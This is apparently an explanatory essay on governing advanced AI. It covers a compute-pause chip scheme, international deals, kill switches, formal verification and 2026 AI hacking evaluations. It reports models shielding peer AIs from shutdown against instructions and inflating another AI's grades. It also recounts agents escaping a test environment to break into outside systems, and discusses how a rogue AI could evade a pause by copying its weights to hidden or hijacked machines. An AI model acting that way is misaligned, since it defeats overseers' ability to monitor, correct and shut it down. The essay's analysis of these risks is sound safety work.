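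*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* comes closer to testing whether one AI would expose another. In its experiments, eight leading models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were told about their past interactions with another AI, then given a task in which that AI might be shut down. Although nobody asked them to protect it, all eight sometimes did so against their instructions, and the rate reached 99% in some conditions. They protected cooperative AIs more, but also protected some that they recognized as uncooperative.

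Some of the models were assigned to grade the other AI and raised its score to keep it from being shut down, Fortune (2026) reports. This is a direct problem for any plan that uses AIs to inspect one another. The cause is less clear. According to a second Fortune (2026) article, the researchers suggest that the models may be copying human behavior or may be generally reluctant to harm others. The article also quotes their phrase "something resembling AI solidarity". An AI that is reluctant to harm others might still report one that was about to harm people.

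Testing Davidson's argument requires a different experiment, because in Zeng and Rudzicz's games a model could refuse to collude but couldn't report the offer to a person. Researchers could add that option and a reward for using it, vary how much reason the model has to trust them, and see whether models from different companies report more often than copies of the same model. They should also include false accusations, because a misaligned AI could try to get an honest rival shut down.

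### People as bystanders

Even a stable balance might leave people with little influence. Buterin warned in 2023 that humans could be pets even in a world of many superintelligent AIs. The AIs might keep one another from taking over and still make all the important decisions among themselves, much as great powers have often decided what happens to small countries without asking them.

Millidge worries that competition could also change AIs that start out aligned. An AI that spends part of its resources on helping people has less left for growth. If two AIs begin with equal resources, and one grows 10% a year while the other grows 9% because it also helps people, the first will have about two and a half times as much as the second after a century. Aligned AIs might also drift by learning from one another instead of from people.

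The outcome depends on whether the AIs that care about people can agree on rules that keep other AIs from gaining by neglecting people. In a follow-up talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge said that people have "no real clue" what a world of many competing AIs would be like.

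## The fallback: a worldwide compute pause kept ready

Hardened buildings, human-steered tools and a balance among AIs all take time to arrange, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time. In *d/acc*, Buterin proposed a "soft pause" as a backup to legal liability. It would be a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two. Other researchers have drafted more ambitious plans, and in 2026 AI companies and governments received the kind of warning that might lead someone to use such a plan.

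### How Buterin's soft pause would work

A simple version would make owners register large AI hardware and let inspectors verify where it is. Buterin also describes a more advanced version, which would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted security chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or phones.
2. Once a week, the security chip checks for digital signatures (codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce) from three major international bodies. At least one of the three has no military ties.
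3. If all three signatures are there, the hardware runs for another week. If even one is missing, it stops.
4. The signatures don't refer to any particular machine, so the same three keep every machine running. Nobody can renew one data center's permission without renewing everyone's.

The bodies would withhold signatures, aiming to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

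He argues that the scheme would barely burden AI developers until someone used it. He targets hardware because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology. He thinks a ten- to hundredfold cut in compute could easily decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast fight against the people trying to stop it. Exempting consumer devices avoids putting kill switches in everyone's laptop. If a government tried to extend the scheme to consumers, the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would also create resistance.

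The all-or-nothing rule is mainly meant to prevent the military exemptions that Buterin expects an ordinary law to include. He also prefers his scheme, which would limit everyone equally, to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to race to a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to accept limits.

Because the chips need all three signatures to keep running, an AI would have to deceive or hack all three bodies to keep them on, while people could stop them by convincing any one. But any one body could also shut down the world's data centers by mistake, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. A two-out-of-three rule would protect against one reckless body, but the AI would then have to deceive or hack only two.

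Buterin admits that both liability and the pause are "temporary stopgaps". He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and his scheme does not restrict laptops. The pause is therefore useful only if people use the time to build lasting defenses.

### A treaty, mutual sabotage and Plan A

Aaron Scher and others at MIRI would start a pause without waiting for a warning. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would hold until people could develop superintelligence safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and limit each training run to 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the cap Aguirre proposed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it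 in a monitored facility. Scher and his coauthors accept that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also concede that it creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on deterrence instead of a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme case, by bombing a data center. The three think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this situation. The approach needs no special chips, but a country has to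 detect a rival's project in time. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than they acknowledge. The approach is also designed to stop a rival from seeking dominance, so it would not help if every country trusted the same misaligned AI.

Plan A, the deal that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, would let AI progress continue under supervision. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how it would work between countries that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them to data centers that both sides audit. They would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment.

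Each country could also destroy the other's newer data centers. The American ones would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones in Canada. Each side's chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from the other. Kokotajlo's reason, as reported in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), is that the world would go on building chips during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the new race would be much faster than the one it had prevented. Destroying the newer chips would return both countries roughly to where they started, and destroying them in a third country would be less likely to start a world war.

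Critics doubt the politics more than the engineering. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both would bargain over their own interests, and that making data centers easy to destroy does not necessarily create stability. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for detailing monitoring and mutual destruction but including almost no procedures for making decisions. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He recommends it because he considers every alternative worse.

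### What hardware exists today

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch can shut off AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI runs on many at once. Some smaller switches exist, such as the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can stop a single agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agents need. This could stop a misbehaving office agent, but not an AI that had stolen other credentials or was running on its own servers.

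The proposal most similar to Buterin's design is a 2024 one from the Center for New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid operating license. Versions of this technology already exist, but CNAS says engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass the license. Plan A's monitoring equipment is unfinished too, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data center. Companies already spend far more than that on data centers, so time and agreement are bigger obstacles than money.

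In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Chips already in use would lack Buterin's security chip. Suppose manufacturers began adding it today, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled every year. After two years, the older chips would still provide a ninth of the total, so withholding signatures would cut compute by about 89%, just short of Buterin's minimum. After three years, the cut would be about 96%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace an AI company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. If they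 are right, governments would have to refit the old chips or put them under guard, because they could not wait for new chips to replace them.

### How long it takes to stop

A pause takes effect only after somebody notices the danger, the people in charge decide to act, someone carries out the decision, and the chips stop. Each of these steps takes time.

AI companies can take months to notice a problem with their models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, which the company discovered only after the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's monitoring has also had gaps.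 According to Axios, one of its monitoring systems missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

A company can quickly decide to pause an AI if stopping is the default. When an AI monitor at OpenAI reports that an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, the staff on duty have to pause the agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Governments have more to work out first. *Infinite Potential*, a paper by the American research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to find out who was responsible. Until they knew, advisers might suspect a foreign government and want to keep their own AI running.

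Carrying out the decision to pause looks easy in Buterin's scheme, because the chips stop if any one of the three bodies withholds its weekly signature. But the bodies would probably automate their signatures, and the chips would then keep running if a body couldn't decide. To prevent that, a body would have to require a new human vote each week. Under Plan A, carrying out the decision might require a country to destroy data centers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that whoever broke the deal could already have disabled the shutdown mechanisms in its chips and be ready to fly in troops to defend the data centers.

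The chips may also keep running for some time after the decision. If the three bodies signed just before the alarm, Buterin's hardware would run for another seven days.

Whether those delays are acceptable depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an explosion about five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

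Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Each tenfold increase would make an explosion five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast by then. By 2040, compute would have grown another hundredfold, for a total speed-up of roughly 600 times (5^4 = 625). If people need three days to notice and decide, and the last signatures remain valid for the full seven days, the chips stop on the tenth day.

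| Speed of the explosion | How long it lasts | What has happened by the tenth day |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | One year | About 3% of the time has passed |
| 25 times faster | About two weeks | About two thirds of the time has passed |
| 600 times faster | About fifteen hours | The explosion ended more than nine days earlier |

So weekly signatures would be frequent enough for a year-long intelligence explosion but not for a fifteen-hour one, even if people noticed it and decided to pause instantly. Daily signatures would cut the longest wait to 24 hours, which is still longer than fifteen, and a data center that lost its connection for a day would shut down. The speed-up is an estimate, and research that has to wait for experiments might not accelerate this much.

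The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much Buterin's pause would slow AI research. Cutting compute by 90% would slow research to a fifth of its normal speed, and cutting it by 99% to a twenty-fifth. Over a two-year pause, researchers would therefore make about five months of normal progress with the smaller cut, or one month with the larger. But if factories kept tripling the stock of chips every year during the pause, the world would have nine times as many when it ended, and an intelligence explosion would then be nearly five times as fast as it would have been before the pause. A pause therefore needs to limit making chips as well as running them, or it may delay an explosion but leave the world less time to react once one begins.

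This is Forethought's main complaint about Plan A, and its title comes from the image of a city holding back a fire while filling its streets with dry wood. Forethought leans toward freezing hardware first instead and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that turned out badly, governments could add data centers later, whereas they would be very reluctant to demolish valuable ones. The drawback is that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning they can't. Secret projects can also get hold of software more easily than hardware. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

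### Would a government go through with it?

Forethought worries most about whether a country would choose to enforce Plan A. Fear of retaliation, which discourages attacks under nuclear deterrence, would also discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or keep its data centers and join the race. Destroying the American ones would not necessarily help China win, because the American project would already be ahead and could have copied its AI elsewhere.

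To keep the cheating country from quickly rebuilding, its rival would have to destroy not only its data centers but also its chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying so much property.

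It suggests a possible fix in which very reliable AI systems are programmed to bomb, without asking a human first, the data centers of any country that breaks the deal. That would remove the delay in deciding, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. The plan would also require leaders to hand AI the kind of military authority that leads to disaster for humanity in *AI 2027*.

Buterin's pause is easier to use because it destroys nothing. If the alarm turns out to be false, the bodies can sign again the next day. A government that doubted the evidence could accept a week without AI much more easily than the loss of its industry, so an early, reversible pause is more believable than a late, destructive one.

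### When a pause comes too late

An AI that expects a shutdown has a reason to copy its weights to computers that people can't switch off, possibly in secret data centers. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. This roughly matches the formula above, which implies that an explosion with 1.5% of the world's compute would be about 19 times slower than with all of it. But no single project uses all the world's chips. If the fastest project had been using a fifth of them, an explosion on the hidden chips would be only about six times slower than on that project's chips.

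However, a rogue AI might need only somewhere to run while it waits, not an explosion. In Karnofsky's example, one copy of a human-level AI needs 10^14 operations per second, roughly what a powerful gaming graphics card can do. Buterin's scheme exempts such cards. Today's best models need far more memory than one of these cards has, so an AI would have to spread itself across many machines and would run slowly, but both chips and models are becoming more efficient.

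If the rogue AI runs on hijacked home computers, a pause might even help it. Withholding signatures would turn off the data centers where defenders run their own AIs but leave the attacker's machines on. The all-or-nothing rule that keeps militaries from cheating also prevents the three bodies from exempting the defenders. Before withholding signatures, the three bodies would have to be fairly sure that the dangerous AI was still inside the covered data centers.

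The mechanism could also fail. An attacker might find a flaw in the security chip, steal the signing keys, or persuade a manufacturer to leave the chip out of some machines. Forethought adds that if AIs reach expert level, a cheater could use millions of them to search for weaknesses in the verification system, and it proposes that AIs worldwide refuse to help with this. But such a refusal could also hinder the people strengthening the system, who have to look for the same weaknesses.

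A pause also requires someone willing to order it. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 despite the evidence against it. Three independent bodies would partly protect against this, because a single skeptical one could stop the chips. But governments that relied on the AI for weapons and economic growth might respond by removing the security chips from their hardware.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

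Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three emergency measures that a country might be able to take quickly and alone after an AI had spread around the world. The country could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or send a specialized tool AI after the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found that none of these is reliable and all could cause catastrophic collateral damage, possibly including nuclear retaliation.

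In 1962, the pulse from a hydrogen bomb that the United States set off 250 miles above the Pacific knocked out street lights in Hawaii. But such a pulse would damage hospitals and power grids along with data centers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. A tool AI would do less physical damage, but it would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI while staying under human control, and people would be trying this just after losing control of another one.

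The internet is designed with so many cables and alternative routes that disconnecting all of it may be practically impossible. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua says this redundancy may be comforting in a war but does not help against a rogue AI.

d/acc has the same tension. Buterin wants networks, power supplies and services that keep working when a government or an attacker tries to shut them down, but that resilience would also help a rogue AI. Solar panels and batteries could power its computers after the grid failed. Buterin's own network, Ethereum, has no owner who could switch it off, and a decentralized payment system like it would let the AI rent more computers without a bank being able to freeze its account.

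The conflict is much sharper for some defenses than for others. Air filters, masks and vaccine laboratories don't give a rogue AI more computers to run on, and secure software reduces the number it can hack and hide in. The conflict comes mainly from large amounts of computing power that no authority controls. Buterin's distinction between industrial and consumer hardware is a reasonable way to limit it, because people keep control of their own devices while someone can still stop the largest clusters. It will protect people less each year as consumer devices become more powerful.

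### How institutions reacted to the warnings of 2026

The OpenAI incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took it as a serious warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6–12 months a group of such agents could hijack computers across the entire internet. He was also worried because AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer.

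Most of the responses were meant to detect trouble earlier. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring and said it wanted fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases. Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. By Amodei's account, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the industry, and the US government moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Evaluators and a hotline could help people notice a danger sooner and perhaps agree on a response sooner, but neither can shut down the chips running a dangerous system.

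On November 30, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that he would extend the delay if needed. No incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work.

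A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thought the model's estimate was slightly low. The estimate is small because Anthropic would continue its other research and development. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that doesn't give the world much more time.

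Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60–90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran these rules through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Lifland used the project's modeling to estimate the effect on an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.

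| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The waits achieve more than the six-week delay because they apply to one model after another. They still gain months at most, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

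Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned in November that AIs might be able to take over within 6–12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Lifland recommended pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

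In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That is a good reason for one company or country not to stop alone, but it is a much weaker objection to Buterin's scheme, which would stop everyone's covered chips at once. Amodei also points to AI's great benefits and believes people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Even someone who agrees with him on both points could support building the switch now, since a company that changed its mind later could stop only its own AI.

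## Can computer systems be made secure against a superintelligence?

Buterin's standby pause works only if an AI can't defeat the security chips or steal the signing keys. Loyal personal AIs and locally run defenses are also useless if a hostile AI can take over the machines they run on. Many security professionals think that nobody can make computers truly secure, and that the best policy is therefore to fix bugs quickly and deter attackers by keeping a stock of undisclosed flaws to use against them. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that computer security will instead end up strongly favoring defense. In his view, an attacker will find many bugs if nobody else has a superhuman bug-finder. But once everyone can use such tools, developers will run them on each program before releasing it, and an attacker who later runs the same tool will find nothing.

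Buterin supports this with a chart of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code, and with the spread of sandboxing, which isolates a program so that a flaw in it doesn't expose the rest of the computer. The chart is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled the figures, and they assume top-quality security techniques. They also count bugs per line, so if the rate falls tenfold while people write ten times as much code, attackers have as many bugs to choose from as before. Buterin expects people to write much more code and to check most of it to a modest standard. But his claim is about the critical parts, where developers can prove that certain kinds of bugs are absent.

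### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification means stating mathematically what a program must do (its specification) and proving that the code always does it. Suppose a banking program stores a balance b and receives a request to withdraw an amount a. If a is no larger than b, the program subtracts a from b. Otherwise it leaves b unchanged. The specification is that the balance never falls below zero.

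To prove this, assume the balance starts at zero or more. If a ≤ b, the new balance is b − a, which is at least zero. If a > b, the balance doesn't change. Each request therefore leaves the balance at zero or more, and so does any series of requests. The proof covers all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 combinations of two 64-bit numbers, while a tester could try a million of them and miss a rare failure.

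Real programs need far longer proofs, and software called a proof checker confirms each step. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine can access. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines, for about 8,700 lines of code. Few companies will pay for that much work, but AI could make it far cheaper. An AI that can solve famous open problems in mathematics can probably also write long, tedious proofs about code, and a sound checker would catch any invalid step.

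### What a proof leaves out

The banking program has a flaw despite its proof. If a customer asks to withdraw −100, the program subtracts −100 and the balance rises by 100. The balance never falls below zero, so the program meets its specification while the bank loses money. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require a positive amount.

Buterin accepts that mistakes like this will remain even with superhuman tools, because the hard part is describing people's complicated intentions. He doesn't think this applies to questions such as whether an attacker can gain full control of a machine that keeps people alive. He is probably right about that, since a rule about which programs may change which parts of memory is fairly short. But an attacker with a power company's legitimate controls could still cause a blackout, and a rule that separates every harmful command from every useful one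 is much harder to write.

A proof about software also assumes that the chip works. In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. No proof about a program running on it would have revealed the error. Chipmakers have since verified much of their arithmetic circuitry. Buterin wants manufacturers to design the production of critical parts around such checks, and suggests starting from IRIS, a project for inspecting finished chips with infrared light.

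Side channels are harder to rule out. These are physical traces of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it uses, that can reveal secret data. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws that could make correct programs leak secrets because of the way most modern processors save time. Many earlier proofs had left timing out of their description of the machine. People are another weakness, since an administrator with permission to edit balances can change one without exploiting a flaw in the program.

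Verified software has nevertheless done well against skilled human hackers. In 2015, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave professional hackers six weeks to take over an unmanned helicopter whose software included seL4. They started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and could not reach the flight controls. A superintelligence might still find something they missed, such as a mistake in the specification or an unknown property of the chip.

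### Why the balance could tip toward defense

For software that has not been proven secure, which is most software, Buterin's argument depends on who finds the bugs. The offense-defense balance compares how much attackers and defenders have to invest to win. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how they applied the question to cybersecurity, using a model of bug hunting in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

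A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equally good tools. Each has the same chance, p, of finding any particular bug. If the program's users install every fix, the attacker can exploit only the bugs that the defender missed:

usable bugs = 100 × p × (1 − p)

On a computer whose owner never installs fixes, the attacker can exploit everything it finds.

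| Chance that each side finds a given bug | Usable bugs if the owner installs every fix | Usable bugs if the owner installs none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Better bug-finding tools make even a well-maintained computer less safe until they find half the bugs, and safer after that. A neglected computer only becomes less safe. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the related point that defenders' long-run advantage depends on their investing in defense.

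A much smarter attacker gains little in this model. If the defender finds and fixes 99 of 100 bugs, an attacker who can find all 100 has one left to use. But one may be enough, and a large network could start with 10,000 bugs, which would leave 100 at the same rate. So defenders have good reason to put the most effort into a small critical core. They also can't easily measure their success. When a tool stops finding bugs, it may have found all of them or only those it can recognize, and the attacker may be a stronger AI model that its developer has not released.

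According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely across military technologies, and some technologies, such as missiles, probably favor offense. They did not claim that investment always ends up favoring defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single verdict is useful, because the balance can refer to the cost of attacking, the damage or the temptation to strike first. A superintelligence might need only one break-in, and the worst one could become far more destructive even as break-ins became rarer and more expensive.

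### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, reported on December 1, 2026, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

The network, Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier test networks. It left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find one that the designers had not planned.

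| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks. By April, the most a model had done was complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

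The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary customer could order such an attack. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals would protect much less against a misaligned AI, because it would act without anyone asking. Its developer's monitoring might still catch it, but only while it ran on the developer's computers.

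Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no security team to watch and respond. In a typical run, such a team would have had many hours to notice an intruder and disconnect machines, so the models might have failed against good defenders. They might also have been stealthier if they had needed to be, but the test didn't measure either possibility.

Active defenders could make a large difference. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get past several layers of defense before someone detects them. The chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect an attack compared with how quickly the attacker gets past each layer. If defenders lose some of their speed advantage, they can compensate by adding layers in proportion. Otherwise, the number of attacks they can withstand falls exponentially. Defenders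 can also slow attackers by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can move or locking accounts. These delays would hinder a very fast AI more than a human attacker, though they also slow legitimate AI agents.

A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but they started with roughly the access an attacker would have after first breaking in. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what a model can do once inside than about whether it can break in from outside. A misaligned AI that already works for a company would start with at least that much access.

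The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute considers the result a lower bound on what the models can do.

The result is bad news for companies that rely on ordinary good practice, but it doesn't test the future Buterin describes, in which defenders would have used tools as strong as Astra on the network first and proved its critical parts correct. Today's systems also vary in how well they resist attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems and left 140 unsolved, although GPT-5.6 Sol had solved only 34.

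### Finding bugs faster than people fix them

Defenders faced a real-world test in October 2026, when the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker without an account run code on a server.

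An outside audit had found signs of one flaw in 2024, but work on a fix repeatedly stalled. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the developers knew of no way to exploit the flaw, and that each possible repair risked breaking other software or causing new problems. In 2026, security researchers using AI tools showed how serious the problem was. The security firm Calif reported the flaws on August 11, and OpenAI and the firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them.

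The fixes came out ten weeks later, on October 21. The developers had first shared them privately with the largest web hosts, but rumors spread in the two days before the release, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Whittaker writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that the private sharing probably prevented many break-ins. OpenAI says AI found the problem before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). But Whittaker also cites Amazon's finding that somebody had exploited the flaws before the announcement, so a few skilled attackers had either found them independently or obtained the details.

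Many owners will never install the fixes. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may not receive them. In another analysis, at least 758,000 of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP used versions too old to get updates. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October fix.

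AI helped defenders identify a danger that had been in the code for more than a decade, as Buterin would hope. But the later steps depended on a small team making difficult trade-offs and on the owners of neglected servers. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. AI could write and test more of the repairs, but somebody still has to decide which other programs a repair may break.

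Figures from elsewhere are consistent with this. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of another widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At the time, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers mostly exploited the kind of neglect in the table's last column.

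Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) cites Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, who argues that defenders also can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker may not care if its AI crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't let a defensive AI disconnect machines whenever it suspects an intruder, because a false alarm could hurt patients. This gap should shrink as defensive AI becomes more reliable, but defenders can rely on it only if it is trustworthy as well as competent.

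### Giving defenders first access

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. To give defenders a head start, it let selected organizations use the model to secure their software through a program called Project Glasswing. Such a program lets defenders move down the table before attackers can.

Anthropic's head start over rival companies was short. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4% of the AI Security Institute's hardest individual hacking tasks and Mythos Preview had passed 68.6%, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI could still restrict what its customers did with GPT-5.5, but nobody can restrict the use of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.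 The Decoder reports that two leading open-weight models match closed models from four to five months earlier on individual hacking tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months at the start of 2025. They are further behind at attacking whole simulated networks, and the AI Security Institute cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

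The PHP fixes took ten weeks from Calif's report, so four to five months would have been enough to write them, but not to install them on every server. First access therefore helps most where the same organization writes and runs the software, as large cloud companies often do.

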